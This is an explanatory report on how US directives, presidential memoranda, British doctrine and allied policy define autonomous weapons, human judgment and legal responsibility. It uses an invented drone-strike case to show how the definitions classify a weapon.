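# How Military Doctrine Defines Autonomy, Control and Responsibility for AI

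## Which documents exist and whom they bind

For decades armed forces have owned weapons that can fire without a human command for each shot, such as the naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Artificial intelligence lets software do more of the work, such as recognising a vehicle in a video feed, following it and choosing which of several to strike. Governments have responded with written rules about when such a weapon counts as autonomous, what judgment people must keep over the use of force, and who answers for the result. Soldiers use the word "doctrine" more narrowly than outsiders, who tend to call all of these rules "military doctrine". Whether a given sentence is an order or only advice can depend on whether it appears in doctrine in the narrower sense.

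The best-known document is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which most people cite as Directive 3000.09. In September 2025, an executive order added "Department of War" as a secondary title; "the Pentagon" refers to the department under either name. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of them. Anyone assessing a particular system therefore has to work out which documents apply to it and how binding they are.

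An invented case, the tank example, helps to distinguish the texts. A unit launches twelve attack drones at a tank formation that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier. Since then the tanks have scattered over an area of 5 km by 5 km, and the radio link to the drones has failed.

### The layers of rules

The law of war ranks highest. It consists of treaties, which bind the states that have joined them, and customary law, which binds all states and arises from what they consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. The most important treaty on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Its Article 36 also requires its parties to check whether any new weapon is lawful. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so American forces have the same basic duties mainly under customary law.

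National statutes and policy rank below the law of war. Congress could legislate limits on autonomous weapons, but the provisions the Congressional Research Service lists require the Pentagon to report to it. The Pentagon must tell the defense committees within 30 days about any change to Directive 3000.09. It must also report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and notify Congress whenever it waives the directive's requirements.

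Presidents, ministers and cabinets issue policy, which ranges from firm instructions to statements of intent. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a firm instruction, the president directs the secretary of war to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September. No revision appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the January 2023 text is still the one to consult. In July, Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions without starting again. Presidential policy is also easy to undo. NSPM-11 rescinds its predecessor, National Security Memorandum-25, in one sentence.

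A directive is narrower and more exact. The Department of War's rulebook for such documents, *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), counts directives, instructions and manuals among the "issuances" that turn policy into standing rules for the department's components. Requirements for the public or other agencies must go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the published collection of US administrative rules. Directive 3000.09 therefore binds the armed services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations, and every other part of the department, but not drone manufacturers, civilian intelligence agencies or allies. It still affects manufacturers, because the services may support only weapons that meet its standards.

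The directive does not ban any weapon, although news reports have often suggested that it does. When the Pentagon reissued it in 2023, Michael Horowitz, who directed the responsible office, called the new text "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense, and described it as a set of requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

Doctrine in the strict sense is the next layer down, the publications that set out how commanders and staffs should plan and fight. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the US services, policy can direct people and assign them tasks, while doctrine supplies "authoritative guidance and standardized terminology". How firmly doctrine binds has varied. In an edition of their instruction on doctrine archived in 2012, the Joint Chiefs wrote that joint doctrine "will be followed". *CJCSI 5120.02E* (2020), a later edition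 that has since been replaced, calls doctrine "official advice" that "should be followed". Both editions let a commander depart from doctrine in exceptional circumstances. Directive 3000.09 ranks above doctrine, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs has to write joint doctrine on autonomous weapons to fit the directive.

Tactics, techniques and procedures rank below doctrine. They are the working methods for a particular weapon or unit, such as when to release the weapon and what to check on the screen first. They can matter more than their rank suggests. For example, some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, and for these the directive relies on the crew's procedures to make it likely that the seeker will find only targets an operator has chosen.

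Rules of engagement are orders, often written for one operation, that set out when, where and against whom a unit may use force. They can be stricter than the law, and governments usually keep the details secret.

All of these layers apply to the tank example. The law of war determines whether the tanks are lawful targets and how much harm to nearby civilians would be excessive. If the unit is American, Directive 3000.09 governs whether the Pentagon could field such drones and with what safeguards. Doctrine and procedures shape how the unit plans the strike. The rules of engagement might forbid a launch based on a 20-minute-old sighting even if the law would permit it.

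### Telling an order from a recommendation

The quickest way to tell whom a document binds is to check who issued it and whom that issuer can command. American directives open with a paragraph on applicability that covers this. The verbs then show which provisions are binding. "Shall", "must" and "will" normally mark a duty and "should" marks a recommendation, and one document can contain both. Under Directive 3000.09, designers "will" leave room for human judgment and certain weapons "must" have the approval of senior officials, but applicants "should" send their requests to a particular office.

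Readers need to know who issued a document to judge whether a verb such as "must" binds anyone. A government can write "states must" in a paper for a United Nations meeting without binding any state. Similarly, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department issued in November 2023, is a political promise by the states that endorse it. The Congressional Research Service counted 58 of them a year later. A state that broke the promise would damage its reputation somewhat but would not violate a treaty.

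Some of these documents also allow exceptions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approval that the directive requires "in cases of urgent military need", and a commander can set doctrine aside when the circumstances are exceptional enough, but neither can waive the law of war.

Even a firm order may give outsiders no rights they can enforce. The closing provisions of NSPM-11 rule out any right enforceable in court against the United States, so a person injured by a drone could not sue on the basis of the memorandum. The memorandum does not formally bind companies, but it can still affect them, because the White House tells agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policy.

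The table applies these tests to the main documents. The version numbers and dates for the British, NATO and Australian texts come mostly from an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion.

| Document | Issuer | Date | Legal force | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, first version | Pentagon | 21 November 2012 | None now; bound the Pentagon until the 2023 version cancelled it | Public |
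| Directive 3000.09, current published version | Pentagon | 25 January 2023 | Binds every part of the Pentagon | Public |
| NSPM-11 | US president | 5 June 2026 | Binds US national security agencies; gives outsiders no enforceable rights | Public, with a classified annex to follow |
| *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* | UK Ministry of Defence | June 2022 | Policy statement; not law | Public |
| JSP 936, version 1.1 | UK Ministry of Defence | 13 November 2024 | Internal rules for the ministry and the armed forces | Public |
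| NATO AI strategy, with its principles of responsible use | NATO | October 2021, revised July 2024 | Political commitment by the allies; not a treaty | Public in summary |
| Position paper on regulating military applications of AI | China | December 2021 | Diplomatic position; binds nobody | Public |
| Papers for the UN talks on autonomous weapons | China | From 2018 | Diplomatic position; binds nobody | Public |
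| Papers for the UN talks on autonomous weapons | Russia | From 2017 | Diplomatic position; binds nobody | Public |
| *Policy Settings for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* | Australian Department of Defence | March 2026 | Internal policy; not law | Public |

The documents in the table serve different purposes. An American directive is an instruction to the people who build and use the weapons. The Chinese and Russian papers are arguments addressed to other governments, and a general in either country may be working under quite different internal orders. Comparing the American and Chinese definitions of an autonomous weapon, for example, means comparing a working rule with a negotiating position.

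There can also be a gap between the layers of a single country's documents. The article on The Cove opens with an Australian officer who has 90 seconds to approve a strike, 30 of them set aside for the legal adviser. An ally's software has recommended the strike with a confidence score of 0.94. The Australian policy of March 2026 supplies principles, but no published doctrine turns them into a procedure for this situation, so the officer has to improvise one, starting with whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies. According to the article, an Australian commander answers to Australian law whoever built the tool. The article is advocacy built around one scene, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it is right on the legal point that using a partner's software does not bind a country to the partner's directive.

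### The steps of an attack

Military staffs commonly divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means detecting something that may be a target. Fixing means establishing where and what it is, and tracking means following it as it moves. In the target step, people choose a weapon, check the plan against the law and the rules of engagement, and obtain approval. Engaging means using force, and assessing means looking at the result and deciding whether to strike again.

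In the tank example, the unit found and fixed the formation before launch and based its targeting on that sighting, but then lost track of the vehicles. Twelve drones must now find and fix them again across 25 square kilometres, and no one can review the result before the drones engage.

The documents apply to different steps. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon by two functions, selecting a target and engaging it, so designers can automate much of the finding and tracking without the weapon counting as autonomous. CSIS considers this definition too narrow now that software can run the whole sequence, and would treat the software that links the steps as a weapon system itself.

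### In, on and out of the loop

Journalists and analysts often classify weapons by a person's role in "the loop", the repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets a person has selected. With a human on the loop, the machine selects targets while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets without needing human intervention. The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to the directive's semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons, respectively.

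"Human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human out of the loop" are commentators' shorthand and do not appear in Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" for all the weapons the directive covers, and the Congressional Research Service points out that this does not require manual control of the weapon. The shorthand also suggests three separate grades, whereas the directive treats operator-supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon. And it can make people think they have more control over a weapon than they do. A "fire and forget" missile counts as having a human in the loop because a person picked the target, even if nobody can call the missile back after launch.

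Secondary accounts can also be imprecise about the directive's wording. The Congressional Research Service quotes the definition of an autonomous weapon with the words "human operator", which is how it read in 2012, when the Federation of American Scientists reproduced it. The 2023 text has only "an operator". The meaning is the same here because the glossary defines an operator as a person, but in another passage a dropped word could change a weapon's category.

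### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Three duties under the law of war apply to the attack itself, whatever the category. They bind people, because a machine cannot owe a legal duty.

Distinction means that attackers must tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. A tank in use by the enemy is a military objective, unlike a tractor in the next field. Soldiers who have clearly surrendered are no longer lawful targets, so the drones' sensors have to detect more than the outline of a tank.

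Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, regardless of what the strike actually did. In the tank example, the commander weighed harm and advantage for one formation in one place, but the 25 square kilometres may include a village that the commander did not consider.

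Precaution requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The lost radio link matters most for this duty. Because the unit can no longer call the drones off, it had to build precautions into the plan and the software before launch, such as a limit on time or area, or an instruction to abort if the tanks had moved. Directive 3000.09 addresses a similar concern by requiring weapons to be designed to break off or ask an operator before continuing if they cannot complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. Drones that have lost their link cannot ask an operator, so they would have to break off.

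## Classifying a weapon under the US directive

The law of war governs the twelve drones whatever their category. Their category under Directive 3000.09 matters because the Pentagon requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before anyone develops or fields them, but exempts semi-autonomous ones from this requirement. To classify a weapon, a reader has to check whether the directive covers it, whether it can choose its own targets, and what its users intend it to do.

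### What the directive leaves out

Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically, from design to use. It also covers non-lethal and non-physical force, so a system that jams enemy electronics can fall under it.

The Department of Defense then lists seven exclusions, most of them easy to explain. Unguided munitions, such as ordinary artillery shells, and unexploded ordnance do not select targets, and a person steers a wire-guided missile to its target. The exclusion of mines is harder to explain. A mine explodes when a person or vehicle sets it off, and nobody chooses that victim, so in ordinary language a mine is about as autonomous as a weapon can be. Treaties and other policies deal with mines.

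Directive 3000.09 also excludes cyber capabilities. A program that spreads through a network and selects on its own which machines to disable needs no approval under the directive.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms such as surveillance drones, but it applies if a unit mounts a missile on one. Human Rights Watch (2023), which reviewed the directive with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, recalls a criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military had first deployed them for surveillance.

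The 2023 text added an exclusion for systems that are not weapon systems, and it is the hardest of the exclusions to apply. The directive does not define "weapon system" and refers readers to the Pentagon's general dictionary of military terms. An autonomous supply truck is clearly excluded. Software that recommends targets but releases no weapons is less clearly excluded, and CSIS wants the Pentagon to count some of it as a weapon.

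The drones in the tank example carry explosives and guide themselves, so the directive covers them.

### Selecting and engaging

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can both select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The directive's glossary defines selecting as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement.

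Autonomy in guidance and navigation does not make a weapon autonomous under the US directive. Gregory Allen made this point in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), discussing a Pentagon official's remark about using AI to improve how hypersonic missiles fly. A missile could steer itself for thousands of kilometres to a target that a person chose and still not be autonomous in the US sense. A weapon also does not need AI to be autonomous, since conventional software can be enough. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes a Pentagon official who expected that some future autonomous weapons would not use AI.

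An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon has malfunctioned. A weapon with a stop button therefore does not qualify if nobody could realistically notice a mistake and press the button before the warhead goes off.

A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may by itself search for, track and identify potential targets, show them to an operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time its shots and home in at the end. The operator must keep control of the decision about which targets to attack.

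The difference between identifying a target and selecting one is small. Suppose a drone's software finds six vehicles in a video feed, labels each as a tank and waits for an operator to choose one. It has identified potential targets, which a semi-autonomous weapon may do. If the software then picks one of the six and attacks it, the drone is autonomous. But if the operator had already selected all six as a group, the drone would still be semi-autonomous when its software chose which tank to hit first, because the software would only be ranking selected targets. How much a semi-autonomous weapon may choose therefore depends on how large and loosely defined a group the operator may select.

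### What counts as a specific target group

The 2023 text defines a specific target group as a "discrete group" of possible targets. Its examples are a particular formation of enemy tanks, a particular flotilla and a particular flight of aircraft. A general class of targets does not qualify, and neither does a particular model of tank or aircraft.

The 2012 directive used the phrase without defining it. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted that version, calls the new definition the most significant clarification in the revised text because the phrase had caused considerable confusion (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023). The new definition rules out an argument that a manufacturer could have made under the 2012 version, that a drone roaming a whole province for tanks is semi-autonomous because an operator who enters "enemy tanks" has selected a target group.

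Tan observes that the Pentagon does not specify how tightly bounded a target group must be. The definition sets no limit on the number of vehicles, the distance between them or the age of the sighting.

"All the tanks in this valley" is a useful test case. Because the phrase names a place, it is narrower than a model of tank, and one could argue that it picks out a discrete set. But the operator may not know whether the valley holds three tanks, thirty or none. Since the glossary equates selecting with identifying, it is hard to see how an operator can select targets that nobody has detected. On this reading, a boundary on a map limits where a weapon may attack but does not select targets, so a drone ordered to attack any tank inside the boundary is autonomous. The directive's own examples support this reading, because each is a group that someone could point to on a screen. It is still an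 interpretation, and Tan finds it unclear how the Pentagon understands the phrase in practice.

### Intention and capability

The directive defines autonomous weapons by capability and semi-autonomous weapons by intended use. An autonomous weapon "can" select and engage targets by itself, while a semi-autonomous weapon is "intended" to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can select and engage targets by itself meets both definitions if its unit intends to use it only against targets an operator has selected, so it could be placed in either class.

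The directive deals with this overlap through its approval rules, which exempt a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode in which its users intend it to work autonomously. A weapon with even one autonomous mode doesn't qualify for this exemption, even if crews rarely switch that mode on. Scharre gives the Aegis combat system on US Navy ships and the Army's Patriot air and missile defence system as examples of weapons with several modes. Some supervised defensive weapons have a separate exemption.

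The directive does not specify whose intention determines a weapon's classification. It can hardly be that of the soldier who launches the weapon, because the Pentagon has to classify it before formal development, possibly years earlier. Other provisions tie the intention to records and training. Commanders must use a weapon in line with its design, its testing, its operators' training and its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. If a use or modification would require senior approval, they must get it first. A unit that lets a semi-autonomous drone search for its own targets without that approval breaks the directive, but does not change the drone's classification.

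Classifying weapons by intention makes their categories easy to change. Some weapons that can operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", in Tan's words, and changing an order or a software setting is easier than installing a missing sensor. A test based only on capability would be too broad, because it would include many homing missiles that armed forces have used for decades without regarding them as autonomous.

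Lock-on-after-launch missiles are hard to classify. Such a missile flies to an area, switches on its seeker, the sensor that guides it to a target, and attacks what the seeker finds. In a literal sense, the missile selects the target. The directive still counts it as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the seeker's "acquisition basket", the area it can sense when it switches on, are ones an operator has selected.

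Suppose that area is a square 500 metres on each side. A crew knows an enemy ship's position and speed, knows that no other vessel is within several kilometres, and times the shot so that the ship cannot have left the square. The crew has chosen the target, because that ship is the only one the seeker can find. If the same crew fires the same missile into a busy shipping lane in the hope that an enemy ship is there, the seeker selects the target and the provision no longer applies. The directive sets no minimum probability, so even a crew that has followed its procedures has no guarantee that the missile will find the right ship.

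### Classifying the tank example

The drones in the tank example, which adapts a case from Tan, are semi-autonomous at launch. The unit has selected a particular formation of enemy tanks, a target that matches one of the directive's examples almost word for word, and intends the drones to attack nothing else. The drones may divide the tanks among themselves, time their attacks and steer themselves to their targets. The age of the sighting does not change the category as long as the unit has good reason to expect that the drones will find that formation and little else. The failed radio link does not change it either, because a fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous even though it may have no link after launch.

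Once the formation has scattered, the answer is uncertain. The tanks are now somewhere in 25 square kilometres. If each drone can sense a 500-metre square (0.25 square kilometres), the twelve together see at most 3 square kilometres at a time, or 12% of the area. The drones have to search, and each has to work out whether a tank it finds belongs to the original group.

There is still a case for calling the drones semi-autonomous. The operator selected particular vehicles, and they are the same vehicles wherever they have driven. The definition lets a weapon acquire, track and identify targets by itself, and the unit's intention has not changed. But according to Tan, such a search arguably breaks the chain of human judgment behind the original choice, even if the unit confines the drones to the area it first sent them to search. The group is also no longer discrete, because its members were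 set apart from other tanks by their position next to one another, and they have since separated.

The answer should depend on whether the drones can recognise the original tanks. If they had tracked each tank continuously since the sighting, the operator's selection would still determine what they attack. But the unit in the example lost track of the formation, so there is no way to know whether a tank that a drone finds now is one the scout saw. The drones can recognise a type of tank at best, so calling them semi-autonomous is hard to defend.

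A second enemy company might also have driven into the area. Its tanks are lawful targets, but the commander did not select them. If the commander meant the drones to attack only the original formation, a strike on the second company would be an unintended engagement, a term the directive uses to include force against any object that commanders or operators did not intend as a target. The commander could avoid that by ordering the drones to attack any tank of that model, but this would change the weapon's category.

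Drones ordered to attack any tank of a given model are autonomous, even if their search is confined to a 5 km by 5 km box, because a model is not a specific target group. The box meets a separate requirement that weapons complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. Scharre reads this requirement as barring the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons with no limits in time or space.

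The drones would probably also fail to qualify as operator-supervised. Even if the design includes an abort command, nobody can use it to stop an attack when the signal cannot get through. Qualifying would make little practical difference here, because the directive's exemptions for operator-supervised weapons cover only the defense of bases, crewed platforms and crewless vehicles or vessels, and these drones are attacking. Either way, the unit would need a weapon that senior officials had approved as autonomous, or a waiver.

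The Pentagon classifies weapons before it fields them, so designers have to decide in advance what the drones will do if the formation scatters and the communications link fails. If they program the drones to keep searching for tanks of the same model, the drones have an intended autonomous mode, and the Pentagon has to review them as autonomous weapons. Drones programmed to break off the attack can still be classified as semi-autonomous.

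### Testing the definitions on real weapons

Outsiders have to classify real weapons from public reports. A Pentagon spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) that the department "cannot comment" on how its review process applies to any particular weapon. The directive does not bind foreign forces, so classifying an Israeli, Turkish or Russian weapon only shows how the directive's definitions would apply to it.

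The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, is the clearest case. In its autonomous mode, according to CSIS, it circles over a region for up to nine hours, waiting for signals that match an onboard library of enemy radars, then homes in on the source and attacks. The radar types in the library are a general class of targets, and no operator selects the individual radar, so the Harpy is autonomous in this mode. Allen reports that the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, openly says it is, while Tan calls it only "arguably" autonomous. The provision for lock-on-after-launch munitions might cover a Harpy sent against a single radar that its crew had already located, with no other radar in range.

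The Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone made by STM, is much harder to classify. According to Tan, a 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya's civil war against logistics convoys and retreating forces, with no data connection between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously. STM disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the entire precision strike.

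The public evidence is not enough to classify the Kargu-2 as it was used in Libya. Under the US definitions, the classification depends on what the operators did before the data connection ended, so the missing connection alone does not determine it. The drone was semi-autonomous if they had picked out a particular convoy, and autonomous if they had released it to look for vehicles. STM's statement about how operators are meant to use the drone is relevant to a definition based on intention, but it cannot show what the forces in Libya did.

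Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition, a weapon that stays in the air until it finds something to attack. Tan notes reports that it can use AI to perceive, select and engage targets without an operator, including where jamming prevents radio control. If so, it is autonomous under the directive, and no operator could supervise it while the radio was jammed. The description comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, so the classification depends on whether Ukraine's information is accurate.

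In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, the drones could adjust course after losing the pilot's signal, identify and rank targets with onboard vision software, and detonate by themselves. But Tan writes that operators had selected the final target groups on their screens, which makes the drones semi-autonomous. The V2U and the Spiderweb drones could both work without a radio link, but they differ in whether a person chose the target.

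The Altius 600 and 700, made by the American company Anduril, could be classed as either semi-autonomous or operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Anduril's Lattice software lets them recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group. The company has marketed them with an "operator on the loop", which would make them operator-supervised. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive that Tan cites, the operator has to make the final decision to engage or abort, which would make them semi-autonomous.

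For the Pentagon, the answer depends on whether the version it buys has a mode meant for attacking without that decision. If it does, the drone needs senior review even if every unit keeps the mode switched off. Advertising is poor evidence of whether such a mode exists because, as Tan warns, contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. An interview from 2023 may also be out of date.

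### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Garamone reported in January 2023 that the Pentagon had updated the directive because of changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment, but had left its core unchanged. Human Rights Watch, a critic of the policy, also found no radical change. But several smaller edits affect how a reader classifies a weapon.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
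|---|---|---|
| Who can intervene | "Human operator" | "Operator", with a glossary entry defining an operator as a person |
| Selecting a target | Determining that a target is to be engaged | Identifying a target for engagement |
| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group; a class or model does not qualify |
| Weapons with several modes | No explicit rule | An intended autonomous mode rules out the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons |
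| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on crewless platforms must not select new targets by themselves | No equivalent sentence |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Unintended engagement | Force that damages people or objects operators did not intend as targets | Force against people or objects commanders or operators did not intend as targets |

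The removal of the word "human" from the definition has caused the most argument. Scharre holds that the core of the definition has not changed. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* argues that removing the word does change it, now that autonomous technologies are developing. The worry would be justified if software could count as an operator, but the Department of Defense defines an operator as a person, as it already did in 2012.

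The deleted sentence about lost communications is more interesting, because it describes the tank example almost exactly. Under the 2012 text, drones that lost their link and went looking for new targets would most likely have fallen outside the rule for semi-autonomous weapons and needed senior Pentagon approval. The 2023 text leads to the same result, since drones designed to behave that way have an intended autonomous mode, but a designer can no longer find the answer in one sentence.

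Human Rights Watch objects to the new definition of an unintended engagement. The definition used to cover force "resulting in damage" to unintended people or objects and now covers force "against" them, which might exclude civilians harmed when a strike on the intended target damages something nearby. A Pentagon official told campaign groups at a briefing that the change was meant to broaden the definition. Both versions also include unacceptable collateral damage, so the change is probably smaller than Human Rights Watch fears.

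Human Rights Watch also notes that the Pentagon deleted several references to "control". One goal in the 2012 text was to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the corresponding 2023 passage omits those words. The official explained that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". The 2023 text still uses the word for semi-autonomous weapons, which require "operator control" over the decision to select targets, where the 2012 text had "human control".

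The Pentagon also replaced "shall" with "will" in the sentence on human judgment, which matters less than it seems to. Human Rights Watch reads "shall" as the word for a legal obligation, but the official attributed the change to the department's style guide, which tells writers not to use "shall".

### The revision ordered in 2026

CSIS points out that the yearly reviews NSPM-11 ordered give the directive its first fixed revision cycle. Three months after the deadline for the first update, the Pentagon appears not to have published one. In the latest news on the Pentagon's plans for autonomy, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) covers a 30 November memo about a new headquarters for the military's drone efforts. The milestones Vincent lists do not include a new version of Directive 3000.09.

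The missed deadline does not cancel the January 2023 directive. According to Human Rights Watch, Pentagon directives can stay in force for up to ten years before the department must update or cancel them, so this one could stand until January 2033. The Pentagon may also have finished a revision without publishing it, but the law would still require it to tell the defense committees in Congress.

NSPM-11 does not define an autonomous weapon and gives little indication of what a revision would contain. The White House does require the revision to fit the memorandum's general policy that military AI must be "controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Operators can do neither with a drone that has lost its radio link. The memorandum does not explain how the requirement would apply to weapons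 that work without a link, so the Pentagon would have to settle that in the revision.

Some senators worried about the speed of the rewrite. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary on 12 June that a "compressed" timetable raised serious questions about whether the Pentagon had analysed the risks to its own troops. In the letter, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that any update that significantly weakened safeguards would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians. Michael Horowitz, who had overseen the 2023 revision, was less concerned. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the Pentagon had drafted the current text to adapt to new technology and that the military would want reliable weapons in any case.

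A Pentagon official also told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text does not require this, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) had explained in March. An army colonel working on defences against drones made the same mistake in 2021, when he said that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision to fire. CSIS replied that no Pentagon policy did. If the revised directive requires a human in the loop, that will be a new restriction.

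Congress may first write part of the directive into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would make the existing review process a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If Congress enacts this, the Pentagon could still revise the directive every year but could not drop the review.

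## Classifying it under British, NATO and other allied documents

An American officer classifies the twelve drones mainly by working out who chose their targets. A British officer could classify them differently, because British definitions depend on how a machine decides what to do. France and Germany set the boundaries between categories in other places, so two allies can buy the same drone and categorize it differently.

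### The British definition of 2017

The best-known British definition of an autonomous system comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2, 2017). The publication defines it as a system that "is capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and uses that understanding, along with what it perceives around it, to bring about a desired state. The system can choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight, though people may still supervise it. Its overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

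An automated system, by contrast, takes inputs from sensors and follows "a predefined set of rules" to produce an outcome. Anyone who knows the rules can predict the output.

Higher-level intent is the purpose behind an order. Suppose the commander in the tank example wants the formation destroyed because it is about to cross a bridge and attack a town. A drone that understood this purpose might detect that the tanks had turned away from the bridge, and hold off. A drone that only searches for tank shapes and dives on them does not understand it.

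Almost nothing in service in 2017 met this test. The Ministry of Defence wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and were "not likely to be for many years, if at all". It also warned staff that manufacturers often describe products as autonomous when British forces would consider them automated. The Harpy picks out enemy radars by itself and is autonomous in the American sense. It would probably count as automated in the British sense because it follows a fixed rule, comparing each signal with a library and attacking a match.

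The forecast is much less convincing now. Large language models can take an order in ordinary language, infer what the person giving it wants and choose among plans, so a drone carrying one might pass the 2017 test. The doctrine does not define "understanding", so whether such a drone would pass is debatable.

The drones in the tank example are simpler than that and are not autonomous under the 2017 definition, either at launch or after the tanks scatter. Losing the radio link removes human oversight but doesn't give the drones any understanding of the commander's purpose. They may not count as automated either. If they recognise tanks with a neural network, engineers trained the network on examples instead of writing its rules, so knowing how it works is not enough to predict what it will do. Such a weapon fits neither definition, and the doctrine has no third category.

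The doctrine may not cover the drones. A footnote excludes from "unmanned aircraft" any system that is not designed to be recoverable and whose main purpose is to deliver a warhead, and the Ministry of Defence gives cruise missiles as an example. One-way attack drones fit that description. The ministry states that every armed remotely piloted aircraft has an assured lost-link procedure, such as circling to regain the signal or flying back to base, but that assurance does not extend to systems the footnote excludes.

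The Ministry of Defence has since withdrawn *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, and the publication's page directs readers to a newer doctrine, *UK Air Power*. Critics still quote the 2017 wording, and much of it survives in a current document.

### Two House of Lords committees

In April 2018, a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, objected to the government's definition in a report on artificial intelligence. It asked the government to adopt one that was "the same, or similar, as that used by the rest of the world" within eight months. *Shifting definitions* (2018), a paper by Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision on legal reviews of weapons, quotes this request.

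One complaint was that British diplomats, who used "autonomous" to mean a machine that understands intent, were discussing something different from most other states at the United Nations. The roboticist Noel Sharkey told Army Technology that most states used some version of a definition under which a weapon is autonomous if it operates without further human intervention after launch or if it selects and engages targets itself.

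The committee also worried about "an ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry", a phrase that Article 36's *Lords AI committee* took up. Britain had promised not to develop fully autonomous weapons, but its threshold for full autonomy was so high that it could keep the promise while buying weapons that chose their own targets. Article 36 argued that such a promise could look progressive without constraining anything.

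This criticism of the ministers' assurance is persuasive, because the definition weakened Parliament's ability to hold them to it. But it does not show that British weapons escaped control. The same 2017 doctrine describes legal reviews of unmanned aircraft before they enter service, and those reviews apply whether or not an aircraft is classed as "autonomous".

The Ministry of Defence said in *Autonomous Weapons* (2018), a written answer of 1 May, that the government had "no plans to change the definition" and noted that the UN's group of experts had yet to agree on one. By November at least one peer had lost patience with this reply, complaining in the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018) that the experts were heading for a fourth year of talks and had already had ample time.

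Ministry officials were meanwhile exploring other uses of the word in an annex to their Joint Concept Note 1/18, *Human-Machine Teaming*. According to Article 36, the annex distinguished several senses of autonomy. Even a simple mechanical device might be autonomous in a technical sense, but no machine was autonomous in an ethical or legal sense, or would be in the foreseeable future. The officials found the term more useful for a relative capability to accomplish a task. In that sense, the tank drones have a good deal of autonomy in searching and steering, and they gain more in choosing targets when the formation scatters. Article 36 called the shift subtle, since the ministry had not replaced its official definition.

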